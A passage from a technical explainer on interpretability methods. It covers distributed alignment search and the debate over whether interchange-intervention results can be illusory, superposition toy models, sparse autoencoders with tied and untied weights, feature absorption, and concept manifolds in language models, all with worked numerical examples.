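where W has orthonormal columns and training also adjusts a separate matrix A and vector b. The new component in the subspace, Ax + b, can depend on any part of the activation. With W = (0, 0, 1), A = (0, −½, 0) and b = 0, for example, the edit sets x₃ to −x₂/2, so the network now flags complaints instead of refund requests. This flexibility is useful for teaching a model a new task, but a successful edit doesn't tell us what the subspace represented before. In a swap, the new component is Wᵀx′, which comes from the same directions of another activation.

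### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The method works as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task, and choose one of its intermediate variables and a width k.
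2. Draw a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has for the source. The result is the *counterfactual label*.
3. Run the frozen network on both inputs, and swap the source's component in the subspace into the base's activation.
4. Run the later layers and compare their output with the counterfactual label, using the cross-entropy loss.
5. Update the rotation that defines W by gradient descent, and repeat with other pairs.

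The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the counterfactual label. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates. The remaining coordinates hold activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this the behavioural null-space.

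Geiger and colleagues give a small example of why the rotation matters. A network receives two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, adds the two hidden values, subtracts 1.8 and checks whether the result is positive. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's p with the source's should change the output to "true". Swapping the first hidden value doesn't do this, because 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. But if we undo the rotation before the swap and redo it afterwards, we get 0.08, which is positive.

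Their first experiment used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and answers "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D). With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 97% accuracy with two dimensions for each equality relation and 100% with eight. The best groups of individual neurons reached 73%, and guessing gives about 50%. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the training data, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

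A perfect score doesn't show what a subspace contains. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", with 100% accuracy. They then trained a second rotation inside this subspace and found, with 97–98% accuracy, that it consisted almost entirely of separate representations of the two words. BERT had apparently stored both words there without yet computing the relation. The same check on the equality network scored 51%, which suggests that network does compute whether the objects are equal.

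Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. In small networks DAS couldn't raise the accuracy of the swaps, which they take as evidence that DAS doesn't construct new behaviour. But the accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A good score in a wide layer therefore needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network of the same width.

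### Choosing or learning the width

DAS doesn't choose k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains it separately for several values of k and keeps the one with the best results. In the running example, this rule doesn't determine k, because every subspace that contains x₃, including the whole space, gets a perfect score. The researcher would have to choose the smallest k with the best score. Extra dimensions lower the score only if they carry other variables that the swap should leave unchanged.

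*Boundless DAS*, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced, learns the width together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and swaps the coordinate in proportion to that weight. A smooth step produces suitable weights:

mᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^((i − b)/τ)),

where i is the position of the coordinate, b is a boundary that training can move, and τ sets how gradual the step is. With b = 2.5 and τ = 1, the second and third coordinates have weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Lowering τ to 0.1 changes them to 0.99 and 0.01, which leaves two coordinates in the subspace.

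During training, the swap uses Rᵀdiag(m)R, where R is the rotation and m is the vector of weights. The eigenvalues of this map are the weights, so it is an orthogonal projection only when every weight is 0 or 1. Each variable needs only one training run, instead of a search over many widths.

### Maximising relevance

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* trains its virtual layer UUᵀ without editing any activations. It uses an attribution method, which divides the network's output among the parts of an activation. For each input, the method gives a *context vector* c that describes how the output responds to the activation x. In the simplest case, c is the gradient. The relevance of a subspace is (Uᵀx)ᵀ(Uᵀc), and *principal relevant component analysis* (PRCA) maximises its average over the data, subject to UᵀU = I.

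No gradient descent is necessary, because the solution consists of the k leading eigenvectors of the average of

xcᵀ + cxᵀ.

If c equals x, this is PCA without centring.

In the running example, c is (0, 0, 2) for every review. The average matrix over all centred reviews is zero, so no direction stands out. The paper avoids this by using uncentred activations from one class at a time. For reviews that ask for a refund, the average activation is (0, 0, 1), the matrix is diag(0, 0, 4), and PRCA returns x₃.

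PRCA is less precise when the class differs from other inputs in irrelevant ways. If refund requests tended to be formal and had an average activation of (1, 0, 1), the leading direction would lie 22.5 degrees from x₃. Its relevance would be 2.41, more than the average output of 2, and the rest of the activation would have a relevance of −0.41. Formality doesn't affect the output, but the projection moves some of it into x₃, which raises the score.

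The paper tested PRCA on image classifiers with *patch-flipping*, which ranks patches of an image by the relevance that passes through the subspace, removes the highest-ranked first, and measures how quickly the evidence for the correct class falls. Lower scores are better. For VGG16, one PRCA direction scored 5.36 on average over 50 ImageNet classes, compared with 7.92 for the first principal component and 9.28 for a random direction. In NFNet-F0, another classifier, the first principal component did worse than a random direction. For a network trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, the advantage of PRCA over PCA was within the margin of error.

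In VGG16, the PRCA direction also scored better than the full activation, which scored 5.97. The paper suggests that the projection filters out evidence against the class. The example above is another possible reason for caution about this explanation, since the rest of an activation can have negative relevance even when it has no influence on the output.

*Disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA) divides the whole activation space into several relevant subspaces. Its objective favours subspaces that are highly relevant for some inputs, and it balances relevance between subspaces so that no single subspace holds all of it. For a picture of a basketball game, four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. DRSA has no closed-form solution, so it alternates gradient steps with steps that make U orthogonal again.

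### Learning which directions a network can lose

*Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* describes Learnable Subspace Projections (LSP), a method that trains projections throughout a network at the same time. Each projection P = I − UUᵀ removes the directions in U from a layer's input or output. The loss uses KL divergence to measure how much the original and compressed models' predicted probability distributions differ.

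Compression works because a projected layer needs fewer weights. Let M be the layer's weight matrix, and let the columns of W be an orthonormal basis for the directions that P keeps. Projecting the layer's input replaces M with MP = (MW)Wᵀ. This is a tied autoencoder placed in front of the layer, with its decoder merged into the layer's weights. Layers that take the same activation as input, such as those that compute an attention layer's queries, keys and values, usually share one projection.

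The researchers compute the initial subspace from both the activations' covariance and the layer's weights. In the running example, if a single linear layer computed the output 2x₃, the initial subspace would already be x₃, so training couldn't get stuck on formality. To decide how many directions to remove from each layer, the researchers remove different numbers from one layer at a time and measure the effect on the output. They then make the cuts that do the least harm per weight saved, and train all the projections jointly.

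For Llama-2-7B, the perplexity experiments used projections trained on text from WikiText-2, and the accuracy experiments used projections trained on a dataset of instructions.

| Weights removed | Perplexity before training | Perplexity after training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Best competing low-rank method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | – | 56.9% | – |
| 30% | 9.4 | 6.6 | 52.9% | 51.6% |
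| 50% | 29.8 | 8.0 | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| 70% | 222.8 | 10.9 | 42.2% | 36.0% |

Training changes only which directions the projections remove, so the improvement in perplexity shows how much the choice of directions matters. With 70% of the weights removed, the shared projection for queries, keys and values keeps an average of 556 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. Random guessing on the six benchmarks would score about 32.5%, so the model retains only around 40% of its original advantage over guessing.

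The researchers call what remains the network's *functional subspace*. It depends on the data used for the compression. They compressed an image classifier by 70%, once using only images from CIFAR-100, the dataset it was trained for, and once using an equally large mixture of six datasets. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was similar, at 85.9% and 84.6%. On three other datasets, however, simple classifiers trained on the network's features averaged 33.0% accuracy with the first compression and 39.6% with the second.

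A behavioural loss can also improve a network. One version of LSP trains the projections to predict text rather than to match the original model. On OPT-1.3B, it removed 30% of the weights and lowered the perplexity on WikiText-2 from 14.7 to 12.9, because the training text came from the same source as the test text. That projection specialises the model, so the subspace it keeps isn't simply the one the model used before. A loss that matches the original model's predictions doesn't reward such improvements.

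### A direction that works without being used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their argument depends on the leakage between axes that can still occur with tied, orthonormal weights.

Consider an activation with two coordinates. The first differs between inputs but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call the first axis *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. Now take the mixed direction

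w = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 = (1, 1)/√2.

If two activations differ by (2, 0), a swap along w adds wwᵀ(2, 0) = (1, 1). This changes the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Swapping the entire activation would add (2, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

The swap can even produce exactly the right output. In their toy network, an input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which is x. Swapping from x′ = 3 into x = 1 along the third unit gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2, 1, 1) and also an output of 3. We can't tell from the outputs alone which of the two directions normally carries the signal.

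To test whether this happens in real models, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and the sentence about Mary and John from the earlier experiments. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this record to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but appears to contribute little. Its 3,072 activations influence the rest of the network only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected.

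Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on these MLP activations and another on the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how far each swap closed the gap between the scores of the correct name and the repeated name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average. The "connected part" is the part of the direction that influences later computation.

| Swapped component | Reduction in the gap | Predictions flipped |
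|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Without its disconnected part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the residual direction keeps nearly all of its effect. The MLP direction's connected and disconnected parts have lengths of 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mix (0.71 each) that produces the most leakage. A wider subspace didn't solve the problem, since 100 MLP dimensions closed 62% of the gap but flipped only 13% of predictions.

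In another test, the researchers trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the effect of the swap to the real MLP's output. The new direction worked even better than the original. Such a direction therefore seems to exist more because of the MLP's position between the two groups of heads than because of anything the MLP has learned.

The same problem may affect research on *fact editing*. ROME changes a model's output about a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by adding a rank-1 matrix to an MLP's weights. It works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with edits along one mixed direction, but only after dropping the requirement that the direction have length 1. Without the disconnected part, these edits had almost no effect. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the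 layer stores the fact.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as genuine findings about distributed representations. They mainly object that the direction Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also fails the test.

In the toy network, the output multiplies the hidden units by (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of any direction lies along that vector. For the faithful direction (0, 0, 1), the connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues swap along this part from x′ = 5 into x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the connected part keeps only 20% of the effect.

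However, this result depends on a vector that is too short. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a squared length of 0.2, so the swap isn't based on a projection and shrinks the change to a fifth of what it should be. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes the test. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy larger.

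Their broader criticism still holds for the toy network, where neither version of the test identifies the faithful direction. The mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has a connected part along the same vector, so after rescaling it passes too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful direction.

The test works only if we treat the first two units as a separate component. The output then depends on that component only through the second unit, which never varies, so the connected part of the mixed direction has no effect. The MLP in GPT-2 is such a component, because the residual stream carries the signal past it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument assumes the boundaries between components are meaningful. If we could rotate the toy network's whole hidden layer freely, the mixed direction could take the role of the faithful one.

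We could also describe the MLP result by saying that two directions carry the signal and their effects on the output normally cancel. In the example with two coordinates, a swap along (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1), and a swap along (1, −1)/√2 adds (1, −1). Makelov and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely in GPT-2. They expect to find similar directions in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all these MLPs contained signals that cancelled almost exactly.

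Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments, because they regard flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, especially as their own studies have reached about 85% on a different task. The gap between scores can shrink by half without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a single component that closes half of the gap matters even if it rarely flips a prediction. Both points seem fair. The MLP result shows that a disconnected part can cause a measurable effect, but not that it can produce a convincing DAS score on this task.

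The criticism of the experiments on facts is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the other fact's answer, and that it probably wouldn't work for any other pair.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got almost the same results, with 70% of swaps succeeding in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP activations. They also traced where the signal enters, and found that swaps succeeded in 11% of cases before layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% after the layer. No single head in that layer gave a result above 0%, so information about the name's position seems to be spread over several heads.

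### Controls that separate the cases

Testing on new inputs catches overfitting, but it doesn't rule out a mixed direction. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP direction on sentences with unseen names, objects and templates, and it still closed nearly half of the gap. Checking whether the edited activation could occur naturally isn't decisive either, because in the toy network even swapping along the faithful direction gives (1, 0, 3), which no input produces.

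The simplest useful control is to swap the whole component. If this has no effect but swapping a small subspace does, the subspace either relies on leakage or carries a signal that the rest of the component cancels. A random-weight control can help decide between these explanations, because random weights are unlikely to contain signals that cancel so precisely.

Swapping only the connected part, rescaled to length 1, also helps. This is simple for MLP activations, where one known matrix carries everything to the later layers. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that every later layer ignores, so they used the 192 dimensions from which three important heads compute their attention patterns. The learned direction had 91% of its length in these dimensions, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

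Independent evidence can then confirm that the direction belongs to the mechanism. Without using DAS, Makelov and colleagues computed the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the three heads' attention between the names. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, while random directions would typically reach about 0.03. They also confirmed that the heads known to record the name's position write to the learned direction.

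Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream where possible. All earlier results at a token position pass through it, so no signal can bypass the swap and leave a dormant direction behind. Some leakage may still occur there, since the learned direction closed more of the gap than swapping the whole residual stream did, and removing the direction's disconnected part brought the two results closer together.

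## When features outnumber dimensions

A subspace can isolate a concept only if the concept has a few directions to itself. But a network may represent more features than its activation has entries, which is called *superposition*. The features then have to share directions, so no linear bottleneck can separate them all.

### What a narrow code can carry

The code of a tied linear autoencoder contains k numbers, each a weighted sum of the features the activation represents. If more than k features vary freely, these k equations can't determine all of their values. For example, with k = 1 and z = f₁ + f₂, the feature values (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give a code of 4, so no decoder can recover which pair produced it.

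The situation improves if the features rarely occur together. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are never negative, at most one of them is active at a time, and the code is z = f₁ − f₂. A code of 3 then means f₁ = 3, and a code of −3 means f₂ = 3. The decoder can recover both values by applying ReLU(a) = max(a, 0) to z and to −z. A linear decoder can't do this, because both of its outputs would be multiples of z.

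### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small models to learn when superposition occurs. Here the tied autoencoder stands in for the network itself, rather than being a tool for studying one. Its input is a list of features, and its code represents the activation. Each feature is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance Iᵢ, which weights its squared error in the loss.

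The linear version reconstructs the features as WWᵀx + b, and the other version applies ReLU to the same expression. Row i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the code. For the linear version, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum penalises features that the code represents incompletely. The second penalises *interference*, which occurs when one active feature changes the reconstruction of another.

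With five equally important features and k = 2, representing two features in perpendicular directions and ignoring the rest gives a loss of 3. If all five directions have length 1 and form a regular pentagon, the first sum is zero but the interference is 7.5. Shrinking the directions to a squared length of 0.4 makes WWᵀ an orthogonal projection and lowers the loss to 3, so representing all five features is no better than representing two. When the features have unequal importances, the best solution is to keep the two most important ones, much as PCA keeps the directions of largest variance.

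With ReLU, the solution depends on the sparsity:

| Sparsity | Features represented | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important | Perpendicular |
| 80% | The four most important | Two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% | All five | Pentagon |

We can check by hand how a pentagon works. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. ReLU removes the negative interference, and a negative bias can remove the positive interference. If every direction has a squared length of 1.447 and every bias is −0.447, the results are as follows, with the features numbered around the pentagon:

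| Input | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

The model reconstructs a single feature at full strength perfectly. In the last row, however, the reconstruction loses both active features and shows the inactive one between them instead. At 90% sparsity, only 8% of inputs have more than one active feature, so such errors are rare enough to accept. At 80% sparsity, the share rises to 26%.

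The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt. Suppose a code has one entry for two equally important features, each active with probability p. Ignoring one feature and predicting its average gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, while storing both in superposition, with weights of 1 and −1, gives p²/3. Superposition is better when p is below 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold drops to 16%. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly sharp boundary in trained models.

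They also trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and found that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features learned. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in models with 1,000 features, most directions have a length near 0 or 1, and that weight decay changes how many features the model represents. Both results come from synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

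A second tied linear autoencoder fit to the codes of the pentagon model can't recover the five features. When the features are equally frequent and independent, the codes have the same variance in every direction of the plane. With k = 1, every line through the origin therefore gives the same loss, and with k = 2, the autoencoder reproduces the whole plane without identifying any direction in it.

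### How many features a layer can store

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the feature's value. *Linear accessibility* means we can also recover each value, to within a tolerance ε, by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector.

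Suppose there are m features and at most s are active at once. If the decoder can be nonlinear, classical results on compressed sensing show that on the order of s log(m/s) dimensions are enough. If the features must be linearly accessible, Garg and colleagues prove that s² log m dimensions are enough and that about (s²/log s) log(m/s) are necessary, up to factors that depend on ε.

The proof that s² log m dimensions are enough uses tied weights. It gives each feature a unit vector, chosen so that the dot product of any two vectors is at most ε/s in size. Taking the dot product of the activation with a feature's vector returns that feature's value plus at most s interfering terms, each at most ε/s in size, so the total error is at most ε. Random unit vectors in d dimensions have dot products of at most about √(log m / d), which is small enough once d reaches the order of s² log m / ε².

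The number of features, m, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so squaring m only about doubles the dimensions needed. The number of features active at once, s, has a much larger effect. Doubling s roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading, but only about doubles them for nonlinear reading.

These bounds cover the worst case, in which all the interfering terms have the same sign. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. Ten such terms could add up to 0.16, but with random signs their sum is typically about 0.05.

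Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound using a theorem that a matrix with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry elsewhere if its rank is too low. They apply it to every large group of features and conclude that some feature must receive interference from many others in the same direction. The bound also holds for classifying features as present or absent, even if each probe has a bias and a nonlinear activation function. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder works this way, so the quadratic lower bound probably applies to it too.

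### Sparse autoencoders with and without tied weights

A sparse autoencoder reverses the toy model by trying to recover a long list of features from a shorter activation. In the tied version,

x̂ = W ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where W has more columns than rows. Such a matrix can't have orthonormal columns, because at most d vectors can be perpendicular to each other in d dimensions.

The map from x to x̂ is no longer a projection either. If the columns active for a given x form the matrix W_A, the reconstruction is W_AW_Aᵀx plus a constant. When two columns are active, each of length 1 and 72 degrees apart, the nonzero eigenvalues of W_AW_Aᵀ are 1.31 and 0.69, whereas for a projection both would be 1. Different inputs also activate different columns, so no single subspace describes what the autoencoder keeps.

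*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, ties the weights so that the same direction both detects and defines a feature. This resembles how a network could read a feature with a single dot product along the feature's direction.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders with untied weights and up to 131,072 features on the 512 MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. The learned encoder was not the transpose of the decoder. For example, three features for different kinds of base64 text had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions were further apart. Bricken and colleagues argue that this separation reduces crosstalk between similar features.

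Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, and only the first is active, with value 1. A tied encoder without a bias gives the code (1, 0.71), and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). If the encoder instead uses the directions (1, −1) and (0, √2), the code is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. A negative bias would suppress the false value of 0.71 in the tied model, but it would also lower the code whenever the second feature is active.

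In a commentary that Bricken and colleagues include, Neel Nanda reports replicating the work and finding a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. He takes this as evidence that the two directions serve different purposes and that their weights should stay untied. Untied weights have since become more common than tied ones, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026).

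But the difference between the two directions shows only that training uses the extra freedom. Bricken and colleagues support their design choices with intuition and anecdotal evidence rather than rigorous comparisons. The extra freedom can also allow an untied autoencoder to learn misleading features.

### Feature absorption

Some features imply others. Every dog is an animal, so a "dog" feature is active only when an "animal" feature is. In *feature absorption*, the code's entry for the general feature is sometimes inactive when the specific feature is present, because the specific feature's entry represents both. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin et al., describes cases in sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models, where an entry seems to detect a word's first letter but misses certain words. Wider and sparser autoencoders had higher rates of absorption, and changing the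 size or sparsity didn't appear to solve the problem.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces the effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature is active 25% of the time, and another is active 5% of the time but only together with the first. Let the general feature point along (1, 0) and the specific one along (0, 1). The pattern that an untied autoencoder learns is approximately this:

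| Active features | Activation | Untied code | Sum | Desired code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| General and specific | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | (1, 1) | 2 |

Both codes reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the untied code has a lower sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the code's entries. To produce the untied code, the encoder uses the directions (1, −1) and (0, √2), while the decoder uses (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. The general entry's encoder direction subtracts the specific feature, but its decoder direction does not.

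These same weights removed crosstalk in the previous example, where they correctly separated two features 45 degrees apart. Here they fail to separate two perpendicular features. If the specific feature never occurs alone, the activations are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which description is correct. A cosine similarity of 0.5 between encoder and decoder can therefore reflect either useful denoising or absorption.

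Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its entry sometimes fired weakly, for example at 0.20 instead of 1.14. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, both entries fired together under a weak sparsity penalty, but a stronger penalty restored full absorption.

Tied weights rule out this solution because an entry that subtracts the specific feature when reading must also subtract it when writing. In the toy models, tying removed absorption completely. Tying also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions had to overlap slightly, but the reconstruction error was no longer zero.

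The result on a language model was less encouraging. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to that work, reports that tied sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B still had problems that looked like absorption. The result does not show whether tying made these problems less frequent.

Further toy experiments suggest a reason. Tying works when the code has at least as many entries as there are features, but fails when it has fewer and the features occur together. In one experiment with 20 features and five entries, feature 12 was always active when feature 5 or 7 was. The entries for features 5 and 7 each absorbed part of feature 12 and a negative part of the other feature. A language model may well have more features than any practical autoencoder has entries.

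The follow-up attributes the advantage of tying to a preference for perpendicular directions, because a tied autoencoder can reduce interference only by making its directions more perpendicular. This preference helps in toy models whose features are constructed to be perpendicular. But perpendicular directions are not always correct. In the experiment with 20 features, all five learned directions were perpendicular to each other, even though two of them were mixed.

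Even a code with one entry mixes related features. In another experiment, a general feature was active 30% of the time, and each of two specific features was active 40% of that time. Both the tied and untied autoencoders learned a blend of the three. We would expect a linear autoencoder to do the same, because the first principal component of these data has weights of 0.80 on the general feature and 0.42 on each specific one. The same mixing could occur in *Matryoshka* sparse autoencoders, which train nested codes of increasing width and are intended to learn the general features cleanly in the narrowest code.

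Adding a penalty on weak activations recovered unmixed features in the toy models, although it sometimes left out the most important feature. It hasn't yet worked well on language models.

### Structure that the covariance matrix misses

A linear autoencoder can also miss a direction when there are few features and plenty of dimensions, as in the earlier case of two hidden factors that are dependent but uncorrelated. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* works out which nonlinear autoencoders can find the factor that PCA misses.

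Suppose λ measures the sentiment of a review and is −2 for angry reviews (a quarter of the data), 0 for neutral ones (half) and 2 for enthusiastic ones (a quarter). Let ν be 1 for reviews with exclamation marks and −1 for those without, and suppose that all the angry and enthusiastic reviews have them and none of the neutral ones do. The average of λν is zero because exclamation marks accompany anger and enthusiasm equally often. If the data are also scaled so that the variance along the direction of ν equals that of the background noise, that direction can't be identified from the covariance matrix.

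A tied autoencoder with one nonlinear unit reconstructs x as wσ(wᵀx), where σ is the activation function. If w has length 1 and z = wᵀx, the squared error is ‖x‖² + g(z), with

g(z) = σ(z)² − 2zσ(z).

Now suppose w starts along the sentiment direction and turns slightly towards the exclamation-mark direction. Ignoring noise, the first-order change in the loss is proportional to the average of g′(λ)ν. For a linear unit, g′(λ) = −2λ, so this average is zero and turning has no first-order effect on the loss. For ReLU, g′(λ) is −2λ when λ is positive and zero otherwise. Only the enthusiastic reviews contribute, and the average is −4 × ¼ = −1, so turning lowers the loss.

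The activation function must match the kind of dependence. The paper defines the *correlation exponent* as the smallest power q for which the average of λ^q·ν is nonzero. It is 2 in the example.

| Activation function | Finds the hidden factor when q = 2 | Finds it when q = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | No |
| Quadratic | No | No |
| ReLU | Yes | No |
| tanh | No | Yes |
| Sigmoid, GELU, Swish or ELU | Yes | Yes |

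Some of the successes have exceptions for particular distributions. ReLU and tanh fail because of the symmetry of g′. For tanh, g′ is odd, so the contributions of angry and enthusiastic reviews cancel in the example.

On new data, the nonlinear autoencoder had a higher reconstruction error than the linear one, even though it found both factors. PCA is optimal for squared error, so a researcher who selected the model with the lowest error would choose the one that misses the hidden factor. The paper recommends testing representations on a downstream task instead, using a few labels. Its results don't show how common such hidden factors are in language model activations.

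### Curved concepts spread over many features

Sparse coding has difficulty with concepts that occupy more than one dimension. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study *concept manifolds*, the curved, low-dimensional shapes along which some concepts vary. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that differed mainly in one concept, such as a colour, a temperature or a day of the week, and applied PCA to the residual stream at layer 19. A few components were enough to show smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so these shapes affect its output.

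A sparse autoencoder could represent the circle of weekdays in several ways. *Capture* means that the same small group of features reconstructs every point, as the columns of a tied linear autoencoder do. In *shattering*, each feature covers a separate part of the circle, perhaps one day each. *Dilution* lies between these, with many overlapping features and no small group that accounts for the whole circle. (For a circle centred on the origin, a ReLU code needs at least three features instead of two, because its entries can't be negative.)

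Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder, with codes 8 or 16 times as wide as the activation. For each concept, they measured how much variance the best few features explained. The explained variance kept rising as they included more features, well beyond the number of dimensions that the concept's shape occupies, which indicates dilution. For the concept of calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features that fired on years spaced ten apart and others that responded to the decade.

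The comparison with PCA is not entirely fair, because Bhalla and colleagues applied PCA to sentences chosen to vary in one concept but trained the sparse autoencoders on general text. PCA on general text would mix the weekdays with everything else.

The method reassembles the shapes by grouping features according to when they fire. It records whether each feature is on or off and fits an *Ising model*, which comes from physics and assigns a coupling to every pair. Features that fire together get a positive coupling, and features that exclude each other get a negative one. Each feature also has a term for its overall frequency, so features that fire all the time don't appear related to every other feature.

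On a test with three known concepts, these couplings separated the groups clearly, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. Similarity is a poor criterion because features covering opposite sides of a circle point in very different directions. When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they hadn't looked for, measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still call this kind of recovery unreliable, because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

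The last step, displaying a group of features, again uses orthogonal projection. Projecting the activations onto the span of the features' decoder directions preserved the shape better than the other ways of displaying the group. The sparse autoencoder, rather than variance or a behavioural loss, then determines the subspace.

### Tied weights on pairs of coordinates

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) try to learn such groups during training. They replace each activation x with the matrix X = xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of coordinates, and train a tied linear autoencoder to reconstruct X. The autoencoder is linear in X and therefore quadratic in x.

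In its simplest form, an entry of the code is (wᵀx)². A *composite* entry adds or subtracts several such squares. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the plane of the weekday circle, then

(w₁ᵀx)² + (w₂ᵀx)² = ‖Wᵀx‖² = xᵀWWᵀx,

where W has w₁ and w₂ as its columns. This single entry measures how much of the activation lies in the plane, so it responds equally to every day of the week. The position within the plane then gives the day.

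Squaring discards the overall sign, so the activations x and −x give the same X. In the running example, a squared entry along the formality axis would be 9 for both formal and informal reviews.

Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. Composite entries reconstructed X better than single squares in every layer tested, and entries that could combine squares without restriction did better still. Five dimensions described most composite entries well. One entry responded to particular years, and another placed uses of the word "drug" between words for common addictions such as coffee and smoking.

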